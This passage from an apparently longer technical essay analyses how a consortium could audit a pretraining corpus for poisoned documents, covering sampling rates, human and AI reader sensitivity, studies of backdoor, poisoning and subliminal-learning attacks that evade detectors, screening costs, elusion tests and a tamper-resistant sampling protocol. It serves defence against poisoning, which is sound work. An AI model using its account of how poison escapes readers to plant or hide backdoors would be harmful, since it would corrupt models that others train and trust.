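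The method depends on accurate records. Monetary-unit sampling assumes that errors overstate an account by no more than its recorded value, and it never selects an account recorded at zero, so auditors have to check those separately. Similarly, if the records list a source as used once but the developers use it ten times, the auditor will read only a tenth as much of it as the rule requires. Text listed as unused would never enter the sample, even if the developers added it later. The auditor should take the number of uses from the final training plan and check afterwards that the developers followed it.

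Document length could be another reason to weight the sample, if an attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text. The 420,000 tokens of poison that Souly and colleagues used would fit into 42 documents of 10,000 tokens each. Their experiments don't establish whether 42 long documents would work, or whether 250 documents of 200 tokens would. The last table compares three ways of drawing 11.9 million documents from the reference corpus.

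| Method of drawing | 250 documents of 200 tokens | 42 documents of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every document equally likely | 95% | 40% |
| In proportion to length | 45% | over 99% |
| Half of the sample each way | 83% | 94% |

Drawing half of the sample each way protects reasonably well against both attacks, although the longer documents would take more time to read.

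## What if the reader does not recognise the poison?

The sample sizes so far are for a perfect reader, but a real one will sometimes pass a poisoned document as harmless. Reader sensitivity, s, is the chance that the reader recognises a poisoned document when shown one. Researchers who test detectors usually call this recall. They should also report the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless documents that the reader wrongly flags, because a reader who flags everything has perfect recall but can't tell poisoned documents from harmless ones.

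### If each miss is a separate accident

Suppose the reader misses poisoned documents independently of each other, as a tired person might skip a line now and then. The audit catches a given poisoned document only if the auditor draws it, which has probability f, and the reader then recognises it, which has probability s. The chance of both is sf, so the formula for the whole audit becomes:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − sf)^D

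The sample the auditor needs depends on s and f only through their product, so halving the sensitivity roughly doubles it. The table shows this for the reference case.

| Reader sensitivity (s) | Detection probability with 11.9 million reads | Reads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 11.9 million |
| 90% | 93% | 13.2 million |
| 50% | 78% | 23.8 million |
| 10% | 26% | 119 million |
| 1% | 3% | Out of reach |

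Even a reader with a sensitivity of 1%, as in the last row, would probably recognise some of the poison if it read the whole corpus. On this calculation, it would recognise 2.5 of the 250 poisoned documents among the billion on average, and the chance of recognising at least one would be 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%.

A sensitivity of 1% may not reflect any ability to recognise poison. A reader who flags one document in a hundred at random also has a sensitivity of 1%. The formula gives this reader the same 92%, but the flagged poison is mixed in with ten million harmless documents and nobody can tell them apart. Sensitivity is only informative if it is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate.

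### Poisoned documents share a design

The more serious problem is the assumption that misses are independent. The 250 documents come from one attacker and have to teach the model one behaviour, so they probably resemble each other. If the reader passes one of them because nothing in it looks wrong, the reader will probably pass the others for the same reason.

In the extreme case, the reader either recognises every document of a given design or none. Let c be the chance that the attacker's design is one the reader can recognise. The audit succeeds only if it is, and if the sample also contains at least one of the documents:

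detection probability = c × (1 − (1 − f)^D)

The bracketed term can't exceed 1, so the detection probability can't exceed c, however many documents the auditor reads. The next table compares two readers who each recognise half of all poisoned documents on average. One misses documents independently, and the other recognises half of the possible designs.

| Documents read | Independent misses, s = 50% | Shared misses, c = 50% |
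|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 11% |
| 11.9 million | 78% | 47% |
| 23.8 million | 95% | 49.9% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 50% |

Whether the reader's misses are independent or shared hardly matters in a small audit, because the sample rarely contains more than one poisoned document, but it matters a great deal in a large one. Doubling the sample from 11.9 million to 23.8 million documents makes up for independent misses, but adds less than three percentage points to the detection probability when misses are shared. If a sensitivity of 1% means that the reader can recognise one poison design in a hundred, reading the whole corpus gives a detection probability of 1%, rather than the 92% expected with independent misses.

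Real readers are somewhere between these extremes, and there is good evidence that how often they miss poisoned examples depends heavily on the poison's design. *SABER* (2024) reports a test in which three graduate students looked for poisoned examples in data for training a model that plans computer code. They knew what poisoning was but not which designs they would see. On average they recognised 100% of one design, 86% of another and 3% of a third. They spent about 21 minutes on the third and 10 on the first, so they didn't miss the hard examples by rushing.

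If those rates applied to the reference corpus, an audit of 11.9 million documents would have a 95%, 92% and 9% chance of detecting the three designs respectively, an average of 65%. An auditor who knew only the students' average sensitivity, 63%, and used it in the formula for independent misses would expect 85%. An attacker who knew which design readers tend to miss would choose it and face a 9% chance of detection.

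Automatic readers show the same pattern. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an older filter, CLIPScore, on 19 attacks against models trained on images with captions. CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits its picture. The filter caught more than 93% of the poison in six attacks and less than 20% in twelve, so its average of 37% is not close to its result for most of them.

The share of known designs that a reader recognises is a reasonable estimate of c only if the attacker picks a design without regard to the reader. A state could try out its documents on the same commercial AI models that the auditor is likely to use, and c could then be far lower than in tests on published attacks.

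### What people recognise

Studies of human readers are small, and most use short texts. In the most careful one, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked seven students, all native English speakers, to find poisoned film reviews. The reviews were training data for a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here positive and negative. The students first spent a couple of hours on tasks that showed them what poisoned reviews could look like, then went through 200 poisoned and 200 harmless reviews.

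Nine of the ten designs reliably corrupted the classifier, and the students recognised between 24% and 78% of the poisoned reviews in those nine. This is a poor result, since half of the reviews on every page were poisoned, which made the task easier. A student who flagged half of each page at random would have caught 50% of them.

*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a test closer to an audit, with one poisoned text among 99 harmless ones. Six doctoral students in machine learning, who had all read the paper about the attack, had unlimited time to look for anything suspicious. Nobody told them whether there was anything to find. Two picked out the poisoned text. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from so small a test, since two out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

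A larger study tested triggers in the prompts people give a model, rather than in training documents. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people tried to pick the one altered text out of five. Their success rate ranged from below the 20% expected from guessing to 97%, depending on the design.

All these readers had an advantage over an auditor, because at least one text in a hundred was poisoned, compared with one document in four million in the reference case. An auditor who has read harmless court decisions for weeks will probably be less alert than a student in a 90-minute experiment. The auditor's documents are also much longer than a film review.

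### What automatic readers recognise

Purpose-built detectors can do much better than people, at least on the attacks their developers tested. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a model's internal numbers would change if it learned from a given example, and flags the example if the change is unusually spread out. Li and colleagues' method, TraceGuard, looks for captions that recur or that don't fit those of similar pictures.

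Two other studies found that existing detection methods hardly worked. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tried ten detector set-ups on an attack that makes a model leak other contributors' training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple statistical filters on poison hidden in data that also raises a model's test scores.

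| Reader | Kind of data | Poison in the test | Poison recognised | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) | Text, fine-tuning | 10% | 100% in all 16 settings | 2.8% on average, 10.6% at worst |
| TraceGuard (Li and colleagues) | Images and text, various kinds of training | Varied | 98.4% on average | 5.4% |
| Best useful detector (Furukawa and Oprea) | Text, fine-tuning | 2% | 39% | About 1.3% |
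| AI judge (Furukawa and Oprea) | Text, fine-tuning | 2% | 4% | About 5% |
| Filter for improbable text (Wu and colleagues) | Text, fine-tuning | 50% | 0% to 2.8% | Under 5% |

The false-alarm rates for GradSentry come from separate runs on unpoisoned data. Those for Furukawa and Oprea follow from the precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall they report.

GradSentry's perfect score held even when the poison made up only 1% of the data and when Zhao and colleagues tried to design an attack to evade it. But the 16 settings cover a narrow range of designs. They combine four datasets with only four kinds of attack, all of which plant the same sentence in the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues also say that using the method on pretraining data, the much larger body of text from which a model first learns, needs further investigation.

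TraceGuard covers more designs, and eight of its 19 attacks concern the pretraining of image-text models. But when Li and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples, the method missed the poison at all four shares they tested below 5%. It also removed between 5% and 20% of the examples from data without any poison. The method works by comparing examples with one another, and a sample of 11.9 million documents from the reference corpus would contain only about three poisoned ones.

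Five of Furukawa and Oprea's ten set-ups found nothing. The AI judge flagged poisoned and harmless examples at about the same rate, so its 4% is what random flagging would have achieved. They had asked it to rate each example's quality and safety, and the poisoned ones were ordinary, well-written questions and answers. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Claude Haiku had a similar problem reading transcripts of a model's training. Only one of the 22 transcripts it flagged was a real case. The paper suggests that a reviewer who knew which kind of action to look for would probably have caught the attack, while one looking for the usual harms could miss it. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

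Wu and colleagues' result is more encouraging than it looks. Their filters treated improbable text as suspicious, but the poisoned examples were more predictable than the harmless ones. One filter separated the two almost perfectly in the wrong direction, so flagging the most predictable examples would have caught nearly all the poison. That filter needs a model that has already trained on the poisoned data, but the result is still a clear case of a shared miss, in which one reader catches almost nothing and a slightly different one could catch almost everything. However, an auditor would not have known in advance whether to flag the most predictable examples or the least.

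### Text that looks ordinary to everyone

Some harmful data may contain nothing that a reader could recognise in any single document. A model that learns from another model's output can take on that model's traits even when the text has no visible connection with them (recounted in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*). Researchers call this subliminal learning, and Cloud and colleagues described it in *Nature* in April 2026. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack on fine-tuning data that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including an AI judge that knew how the attack worked.

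In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found subliminal learning in plain English sentences that had passed strict content checks. Training on these sentences raised a model's preference for a particular animal by up to 19 percentage points. But only two of the five preferences they tried carried over strongly, and the same model both wrote the sentences and learned from them. They tested no harmful traits, and they relied mainly on AI models to check the sentences, without a systematic human check.

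For data like this, c is close to zero for anyone who judges documents one at a time, and a larger sample does not help. An auditor would have to rely on other evidence, such as records of which model generated a text, or tests of the finished model. Draganov and colleagues found that such tests sometimes revealed their attack, though less often when the planted behaviour needed a trigger.

### Can poison be both few and unrecognisable?

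The worst case for a sampling audit is a few hundred poisoned documents that nobody can recognise. This may be hard to achieve, because such a small number of documents has to affect the model strongly, and whatever gives them that effect may also make them stand out. The documents in the 250-document result, for instance, broke into gibberish, which is more conspicuous than most poison.

Attacks that look ordinary have tended to need a large share of the training data. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the poisoned share of the dataset rather than on the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In Gisler and colleagues' main tests, all the training text came from the model with the planted preference. If a pretraining attack of this kind also needed a large share, a contributor who supplied 600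 million of a billion documents might be able to carry it out, but one who supplied 20 million could not, because those documents would make up only 2% of the corpus.

Efforts to hide poison can also weaken it. Li and colleagues let an attacker with full knowledge of TraceGuard adapt to it. In one case, TraceGuard's recall fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87% to 8%. You and Lowd's students missed 94% of the poisoned reviews from the tenth attack design, but that attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

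However, the trade-off is unreliable. Another attack design in You and Lowd's study succeeded more than 99% of the time with only about 350 poisoned reviews in a dataset of some 7,000, and the students still missed 64% of its poisoned text. When Li and colleagues adapted a different attack, recall fell to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose to 16%, from less than 2% before the change.

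Furukawa and Oprea's study is the closest to the worst case. They added between 50 and 200 poisoned examples to about 5,000 harmless ones. With 50, one model revealed 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The size of the dataset made little difference to how much the models leaked when the number of poisoned examples was fixed. Most detectors missed most of the poisoned examples. A consortium whose members contribute confidential text would have good reason to worry about such an attack on its fine-tuning data.

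Nobody appears to have tested the same combination in pretraining, where a few hundred ordinary-looking documents among billions would have to produce a harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning results are a poor guide because 50 examples in 5,000 is 1% of the data, 40,000 times the share in the reference case. An auditor can't rule the combination out, and shouldn't assume that a reader who is good at spotting published attacks would recognise it.

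### Different readers

If misses are shared, the auditor should use part of the effort on a second reader that works differently. Suppose the auditor has capacity for 23.8 million reads, split between two readers that each recognise half of the possible designs. If the readers recognise designs independently of each other, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them recognises a given design.

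| Use of 23.8 million reads | Independent misses, s = 50% | Shared misses, c = 50% for each reader |
|---|---|---|
| One reader reads all of them | 95% | 50% |
| Two readers read the same 11.9 million | 89% | 71% |
| Two readers read 11.9 million different documents each | 95% | 72% |

The last plan is at least as good as the others in both columns, so the auditor should divide the sample at random between the readers rather than have both read everything. The gain depends on how different the readers are. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well miss the same designs, in which case the second adds little. A person and a model are more likely to complement each other, as are a model that reads the text and a method like GradSentry that measures the text's effect on training.

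### Planted test documents

The auditor can measure a reader's sensitivity by planting test documents. Someone independent of the reader writes documents with a harmless planted behaviour, such as the rhyming recipes, and mixes them into the reader's pile. The reader doesn't know which they are or how many there are. Afterwards the auditor counts how many the reader flagged. The test documents must never enter the training corpus, or the audit would itself add poison.

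Suppose the reader catches all 300 of 300 test documents. If the true sensitivity s were 99%, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that s is above about 99%. If the reader catches 30 out of 30, the same lower bound is only about 90%. If the reader catches 270 out of 300, the best estimate of s is 90%, and the auditor can be 95% confident that s is at least about 87%.

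The result holds only for documents like the ones in the test. A reader who catches every poisoned English recipe may miss a poisoned passage in a long Portuguese court decision. A consortium working in 35 languages would need 10,500 test documents for the same assurance in each language. A person spending three minutes on each could read them in about 525 hours, a tiny part of the work of auditing a sample of 11.9 million documents. The auditor would also have to repeat the test after changing the AI model or its instructions.

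Another flaw in the test is that human readers may become more alert when they keep finding poison. Three hundred test documents among a million would make poison 1,200 times as common as in the reference case. An AI model that judges each document in a separate session has no memory of earlier ones, so the number of test documents can't affect its judgement.

Planted documents provide much less information about c, because 300 documents of one design still test only one design. If the reader recognises all of ten different designs, selected at random from those an attacker might use, the auditor can be 95% confident only that c is above 74%. The reader would have to recognise all of 59 designs to put c above 95% with the same confidence. By the same reasoning, GradSentry's success against four kinds of attack gives 95% confidence only that c is above 47%. These figures are optimistic, because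 an attacker doesn't choose a design at random and has every reason to look for one the auditor hasn't thought of planting.

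## Why sample at all if a machine can read every document?

Sampling saves a great deal of work when people do the reading. In the reference case, an auditor must read 11.9 million sampled documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. Even at one minute per document, only enough to skim 750 words, this would take people about 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work, and cost about $10 million at an assumed $50 an hour.

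The same sample contains about 12 billion tokens, and the whole corpus contains 1 trillion. At current prices, a small AI model can read the whole corpus for much less than people would charge to skim the sample.

### The price of machine reading

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's cheapest model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 and $40, 80 times as much.

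The table assumes 200 tokens of instructions per document. The model either gives a 50-token verdict or reasons in writing first, for 500 tokens in all.

| Reader | Answer | Sample of 11.9 million documents | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 tokens | $1,700 | $145,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 500 tokens | $4,400 | $370,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 50 tokens | $138,000 | $11.6 million |
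| Claude Fable 5.2 | 500 tokens | $352,000 | $29.6 million |

An audit can usually wait for its results, which makes it cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. Other companies charge similar amounts. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the large model GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, with the same batch discount.

Prices for small models have been falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. OpenAI charges enterprise customers half that price for GPT-6 Luna. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level.

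Training a frontier model costs far more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a model from 2025, cost $490 million to train, though the estimate relies partly on vague company statements. Haiku could read the whole reference corpus and give short verdicts for 0.03% of that amount, and Fable could do so for 2.4%. But a training run of that size would probably use much more text. For 10 trillion tokens, the shares would be 0.3% and 24%, so having Fable read everything would be a serious expense.

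The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research and development computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it spent $11.6 million, Fable's price for the reference corpus, about every two and a half hours.

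The choice of model matters more for a small consortium. Reading Latam-GPT's 70 billion tokens would cost about $7,000 with Haiku and $560,000 with Fable, not counting output. The Fable cost is about as much as the project's reported funding. To keep the Haiku cost that low, the auditor would have to split up the longest books, because Haiku costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

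When a machine reads the documents, the auditor is more likely to be limited by a shortage of people to check what it flags, or by a lack of permission to show it the text, than by the number of documents.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a machine reads all one billion documents and flags suspicious ones for people to check. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it flags a million harmless documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Checking them at one minute each would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $830,000, nearly six times the cost of having Haiku read the documents.

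| False-alarm rate | Harmless documents flagged | Hours of checking at one minute each | Flags that are real, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 833,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 167,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 17,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,700 | 1 in 400 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. GradSentry recognised all the poison in its tests but also flagged an average of 2.8% of the clean data, which would mean 28 million false alarms here. Above a rate of about 1.2%, people would have more flagged documents to check than if they read a random sample of 11.9 million.

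An auditor who only wants to know whether the corpus contains any poison doesn't have to check every flag. If the screen caught all 250 poisoned documents, a random 12,000 of its million flags would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and people could check those in 200 hours. But the auditor could get the same chance, with the same hours of checking, by screening only a random 1.19% of the corpus and checking everything flagged. Screening the whole corpus is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor can use the extra flags.

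A stronger model such as Fable could reread a million flagged documents, with 500 tokens of reasoning on each, for about $30,000. If it cleared 99% of the harmless ones, people would have about 10,000 left to check, which would take 170 hours. The 99% is an assumption, and Fable might also clear some of the poisoned documents.

The auditor could also look for flagged documents that resemble each other. A full screen could group all 250 poisoned documents, whereas a sample of 11.9 million documents contains only about three of them.

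### Testing what the screen passed

People who check only the flagged documents learn nothing about the poison that the screen missed. In a two-stage audit, another reader therefore also examines a random sample of the unflagged documents. Lawyers use a similar procedure called an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search.

Parties to a lawsuit often have to search large collections of emails and files. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes this task as identifying the documents that meet certain criteria, typically set by an adversary. When software does part of the work, the other side may reasonably ask what it missed. ACEDS, an association of electronic-discovery specialists, defines an elusion sample as a random sample of all the documents that a party doesn't plan to hand over or have people review. The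 share of relevant documents in this sample gives an estimate of how many remain among all the documents set aside.

The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan in which the two sides were "bitterly divided" over emails. They agreed to an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of its search and carry out an elusion test. The test covered documents that matched none of the search terms and documents that the plaintiff's reviewers had read and judged irrelevant. A data auditor should likewise sample the documents that the machine flagged but people cleared, because the people may have been wrong.

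These tests can use small samples. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a software manual, describes a test in which the user either fixes the number of documents or chooses a confidence level and a margin of error. For 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, a common textbook calculation gives about 385 documents. If 50 poisoned documents were left among a billion, a sample of 385 would have about one chance in 50,000 of including any of them.

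Small samples make more sense in a lawsuit, where the question is usually whether a party's search was reasonable and a few missed emails may not matter. Even there, ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. It recommends also sampling documents reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant.

The overestimate could be large in an audit of training data. Suppose the screen and the people checking its flags find 200 of the 250 poisoned documents. The auditor then reads a million of the unflagged documents and finds none of the other 50, which has a 95% chance of happening even if the auditor recognizes every poisoned document they read. The auditor would estimate that the screen caught 100% of the poisoned documents, when it caught 80%.

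Reviewers' expectations can also affect the result. Someone who knows that every document in a pile has passed the screen will expect to find nothing. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for comparing machine-assisted review with exhaustive manual review without letting the validation sample bias the result. For a similar reason, a data auditor should mix flagged, unflagged and planted test documents and not tell the reviewers which are which.

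Another difficulty is deciding when to stop reading. In some legal reviews, a model keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions and chooses what they read next. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that most rules for ending such a review lack valid statistical guarantees, and they developed sample-based rules that have them. An auditor who checks the most suspicious documents first faces the same problem. A long run of harmless documents may mean that there is no poison, or that the model has ranked it near the bottom.

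### How large should the elusion test be?

The more poisoned documents a screen catches, the harder it is to find the rest by random sampling. If it removes 200 of the 250 poisoned documents, the other 50 are somewhere among about 999 million unflagged ones. By the usual sample-size formula, an auditor would have to read about 58 million of those for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, nearly five times as many as if all 250 were still there.

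| Poisoned documents the screen removed | Poisoned documents left | Random reads for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 11.9 million |
| 125 | 125 | 24 million |
| 200 | 50 | 58 million |
| 240 | 10 | 259 million |
| 249 | 1 | 949 million |

People would need nearly a million hours to do 58 million reads at one minute each. Fable could do them for about $670,000 if it wrote short verdicts, though it would produce false alarms of its own.

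However, an auditor may not need to find the last 50. Once people have confirmed 200 poisoned documents, the consortium can search the rest of the corpus for similar text. The remaining 50 may also be too few for the attack to work, since 100 were not enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiments.

The elusion test matters more when people have checked the flags and found no poison. The corpus may be clean, or the attacker may have used a design that the screen can't recognise, in which case all 250 poisoned documents are still there. The auditor should therefore plan for 250 and draw about 11.9 million unflagged documents. Rerunning the same screen on them would be pointless, because it would probably pass them again. Fable could read them for between $138,000 and $352,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would then have about 12,000 flags to check.

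### A better reader or more documents?

Reading the whole corpus with Haiku would cost $145,000. For the same money, Fable could read a random sample of 12.5 million documents, which has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. If a model recognises either all poisoned documents of a given design or none, Fable's sample is more likely to reveal the attack as long as Fable is at least 5% more likely than Haiku to recognise the attacker's design. This would be true, for example, if Fable recognised 53% of the possible designs and Haiku 50%.

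If a machine's misses are independent of one another, reading every document is more likely to find the poison. A machine with a sensitivity of only 10% would almost certainly recognise at least one of the 250 poisoned documents if it read the whole corpus, while one with a sensitivity of 50% would have a 79% chance of doing so if it read only the sample. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would have to check a million false alarms from the full reading, compared with 12,500 from the sample.

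An auditor rarely knows how a model's misses are related, so it would be sensible to spend $145,000 on each of two checks. A cheap model screens every document, and a strong one reads a random sample that includes documents the screen passed. The auditor should also record which model judged each document, because Anthropic's safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to models less capable than Fable.

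### Where people still need a random sample

Some checks take too long to apply to every document. An expert might spend an hour on a single court decision, comparing it with the court's own copy and asking why anyone would have changed it. At that rate, a team could check 10,000 documents in 10,000 hours. A random sample of that size would almost certainly contain no poisoned documents if there were only 250, but would contain some if there were 500,000. This kind of check is therefore a reasonable defence against the largest attacks, especially those that AI readers tend to miss.

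A small random sample is also the best way to test a screen before paying for a full run. Haiku could read 100,000 documents for about $15. If it flagged 100 of them, the auditor could expect about a million flags from the full corpus. If it flagged 5,000, the auditor would know to improve the instructions before the full run.

Random sampling is also useful for languages that the screen handles badly. Suppose 20 million of the documents are in such languages. A random sample would need 238,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned document. At one minute each, native speakers could read the sample in about 4,000 hours, which is feasible for a consortium whose members speak those languages.

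Finally, a contributor may refuse to let a machine read everything. A court or ministry might object to sending its files to a foreign company, particularly since Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The contributor might still let auditors read some documents on its own premises. If it delivered 20 million documents and allowed 100,000 reads, a random sample of that size would have a 71% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents. The contributor could instead run an agreed open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The model could read every document without the text leaving the building, but the other members would have to trust the contributor to report what the model flagged.

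## Can a contributor influence which documents are drawn?

Every figure so far assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list and that nobody can predict or repeat the draw. If a contributor can predict or repeat it, a larger sample may not help. Suppose a contributor delivers 20 million documents and learns beforehand which 238,000 the auditor will read. It can put its 250 poisoned documents among those the auditor won't read, and the chance that the auditor draws at least one of them falls from 95% to zero.

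Members may also distrust the auditor, who could keep an ally's documents out of the sample. A consortium therefore needs a draw that every member can check.

### Fix the documents first, then draw

The contributor has to fix its text before anyone can know the sample. It does this by publishing a hash of each document, a kind of checksum. The common SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The published hashes therefore commit the contributor to the exact wording of every document without revealing any of it.

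The sample then depends on a random number that did not exist when the contributor published the hashes. Such numbers can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that releases a new one at regular intervals. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a simple way to use one. The auditor publishes a statement that describes the procedure and names a future time. When the beacon releases its number at that time, the auditor hashes the statement and the number together to get a seed, and a fixed calculation turns the seed into a sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The contributor can't know the sample in advance, and the auditor can't bias it or be accused of doing so.

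### The NoCherry protocol

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, which Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff published in November 2026, turns this idea into a complete protocol called NoCherry. With a contributor as the data holder, it works like this:

1. The contributor combines each document's hash with a secret random number, called a salt, and hashes the result again. Without salts, an outsider could test whether a particular document is on the list by hashing a copy of it.
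2. The contributor lists the salted hashes, adds the sampling rate and the number of the beacon's current round, and signs the whole list with its private key.
3. It sends the list to several independent servers. The sample will depend on the beacon's number from two rounds later. Each server records when the list arrived and rejects it if that number is due within a second or is already out.
4. The beacon releases the number. Each server combines it with the hash of the list to get a seed, which determines the sample.
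5. Each server returns a signed receipt that states the arrival time and the sample.
6. The contributor hands over the sampled documents with their salts. Anyone can now check that each document matches its hash and that the seed picks exactly these documents.

The list specifies which beacon round to use. The beacon releases a number every three seconds, so servers that each chose a round by arrival time could use different numbers and draw different samples. In tests with three servers, those that accepted the same list always used the same round.

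Apart from standard cryptography, the protocol relies on two assumptions about people. One is that the operator of at least one required server reports arrival times honestly. A consortium can have every member run a server and require receipts from all of them, so that each member only has to trust its own.

The other assumption is that the beacon's operators don't collude. NoCherry's beacon, drand, is a joint project of 15 independent organisations. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controlled more than half of the network's nodes could calculate every future number but could not change any.

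A contributor that knew the number in advance could cheat. Because the seed also depends on the list, the contributor could keep reordering its list until the calculated sample contained no poisoned documents. If the audit had a 95% chance of selecting at least one poisoned document, this would take about 20 attempts on average, all on the contributor's own computers.

A state might be able to hack or pressure enough operators to do this. NIST suggests adding a secret value to the seed and publishing a commitment to it beforehand. In a consortium, every member could publish the hash of a secret number before the draw and reveal the number afterwards. As long as one member kept its number secret until then, nobody could have predicted the seed. A member that disliked the emerging result might refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should count a refusal as failing the audit.

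### The cost for a billion documents

Karamuk and colleagues measured the protocol's resource use on a laptop, mostly with 100,000 items. The last column extrapolates their measurements to the reference case, assuming that resource use grows linearly and that a trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes.

| Task | Measured cost | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the list | 67 bytes per document | 67 GB |
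| Hashing the text | 25 seconds for 10 GiB | 2.6 hours |
| Salting the hashes and building the list | 0.2 seconds for 100,000 documents | 33 minutes |
| Signing the list | 0.085 seconds for 100,000 documents | 14 minutes |
| Checking a receipt and recomputing the sample | 0.12 seconds for 100,000 documents | 20 minutes |
| Proofs for the sampled documents | 291 bytes each | 3.5 GB for 11.9 million |

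None of this takes much work compared with reading the sample, and the 67 GB list fits on an ordinary USB stick. But a contributor has only two to five seconds after signing to get the list to every server, and sending 67 GB in five seconds would take a connection of more than 100 gigabits per second. An audit of this size should instead use a beacon number from much later, such as the next day. The wait adds little to the length of the audit, because reading the sample will take far longer.

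The contributor could also send a much shorter commitment, the root of a Merkle tree. To compute it, a computer hashes the document hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses such a root to commit to a list of training documents. The root is 32 bytes however long the list is, and changing any document changes it. To prove that one document belongs to a list of a billion, the contributor supplies about 30 other hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version of their protocol to future work. The consortium should still keep the full list to check what goes into training.

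### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A contributor that can't predict the draw might secretly repeat it. It could register many versions of the same list, each with different salts or a different order, and show the auditor only a version whose sample contains no poison. If each draw has probability P of including a poisoned document, the chance that at least one of g independent draws contains no poison is 1 − P^g.

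| Secret draws | Chance of escape, 95% audit | Chance of escape, 99% audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

A contributor who can try five random samples has a 23% chance of finding one that passes, even if the audit catches the poisoning in 95% of samples. At the measured speeds, a contributor with 20 million documents could prepare a new version in about a minute, so a hundred attempts would be easy.

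A larger sample can make up for repeated draws if the auditor knows how many to allow for. Keeping the chance of missing the poisoned documents at 5% would take 18.2 million reads for five draws and 29.8 million for a hundred, compared with 11.9 million for one. Preventing repeated draws would take much less work than reading these larger samples.

NoCherry gives each audit a name, which the parties agree on in advance. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so only one list can collect all the required receipts. But the contributor sees the sample as soon as the beacon releases its number. If the sample looks bad, the contributor could abandon the audit, blame a server for not responding, and ask to start again under a new name.

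The auditor therefore asks the servers directly which list they hold under the agreed name. If they hold one, the contributor has to complete that audit or fail it. This rule is strict, because a genuine fault at one server also fails the audit. It does nothing against a contributor that registers under several identities. That is a serious problem on the open internet, but a consortium knows its members and can give each a single signing key.

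### Documents that the contributor cannot produce

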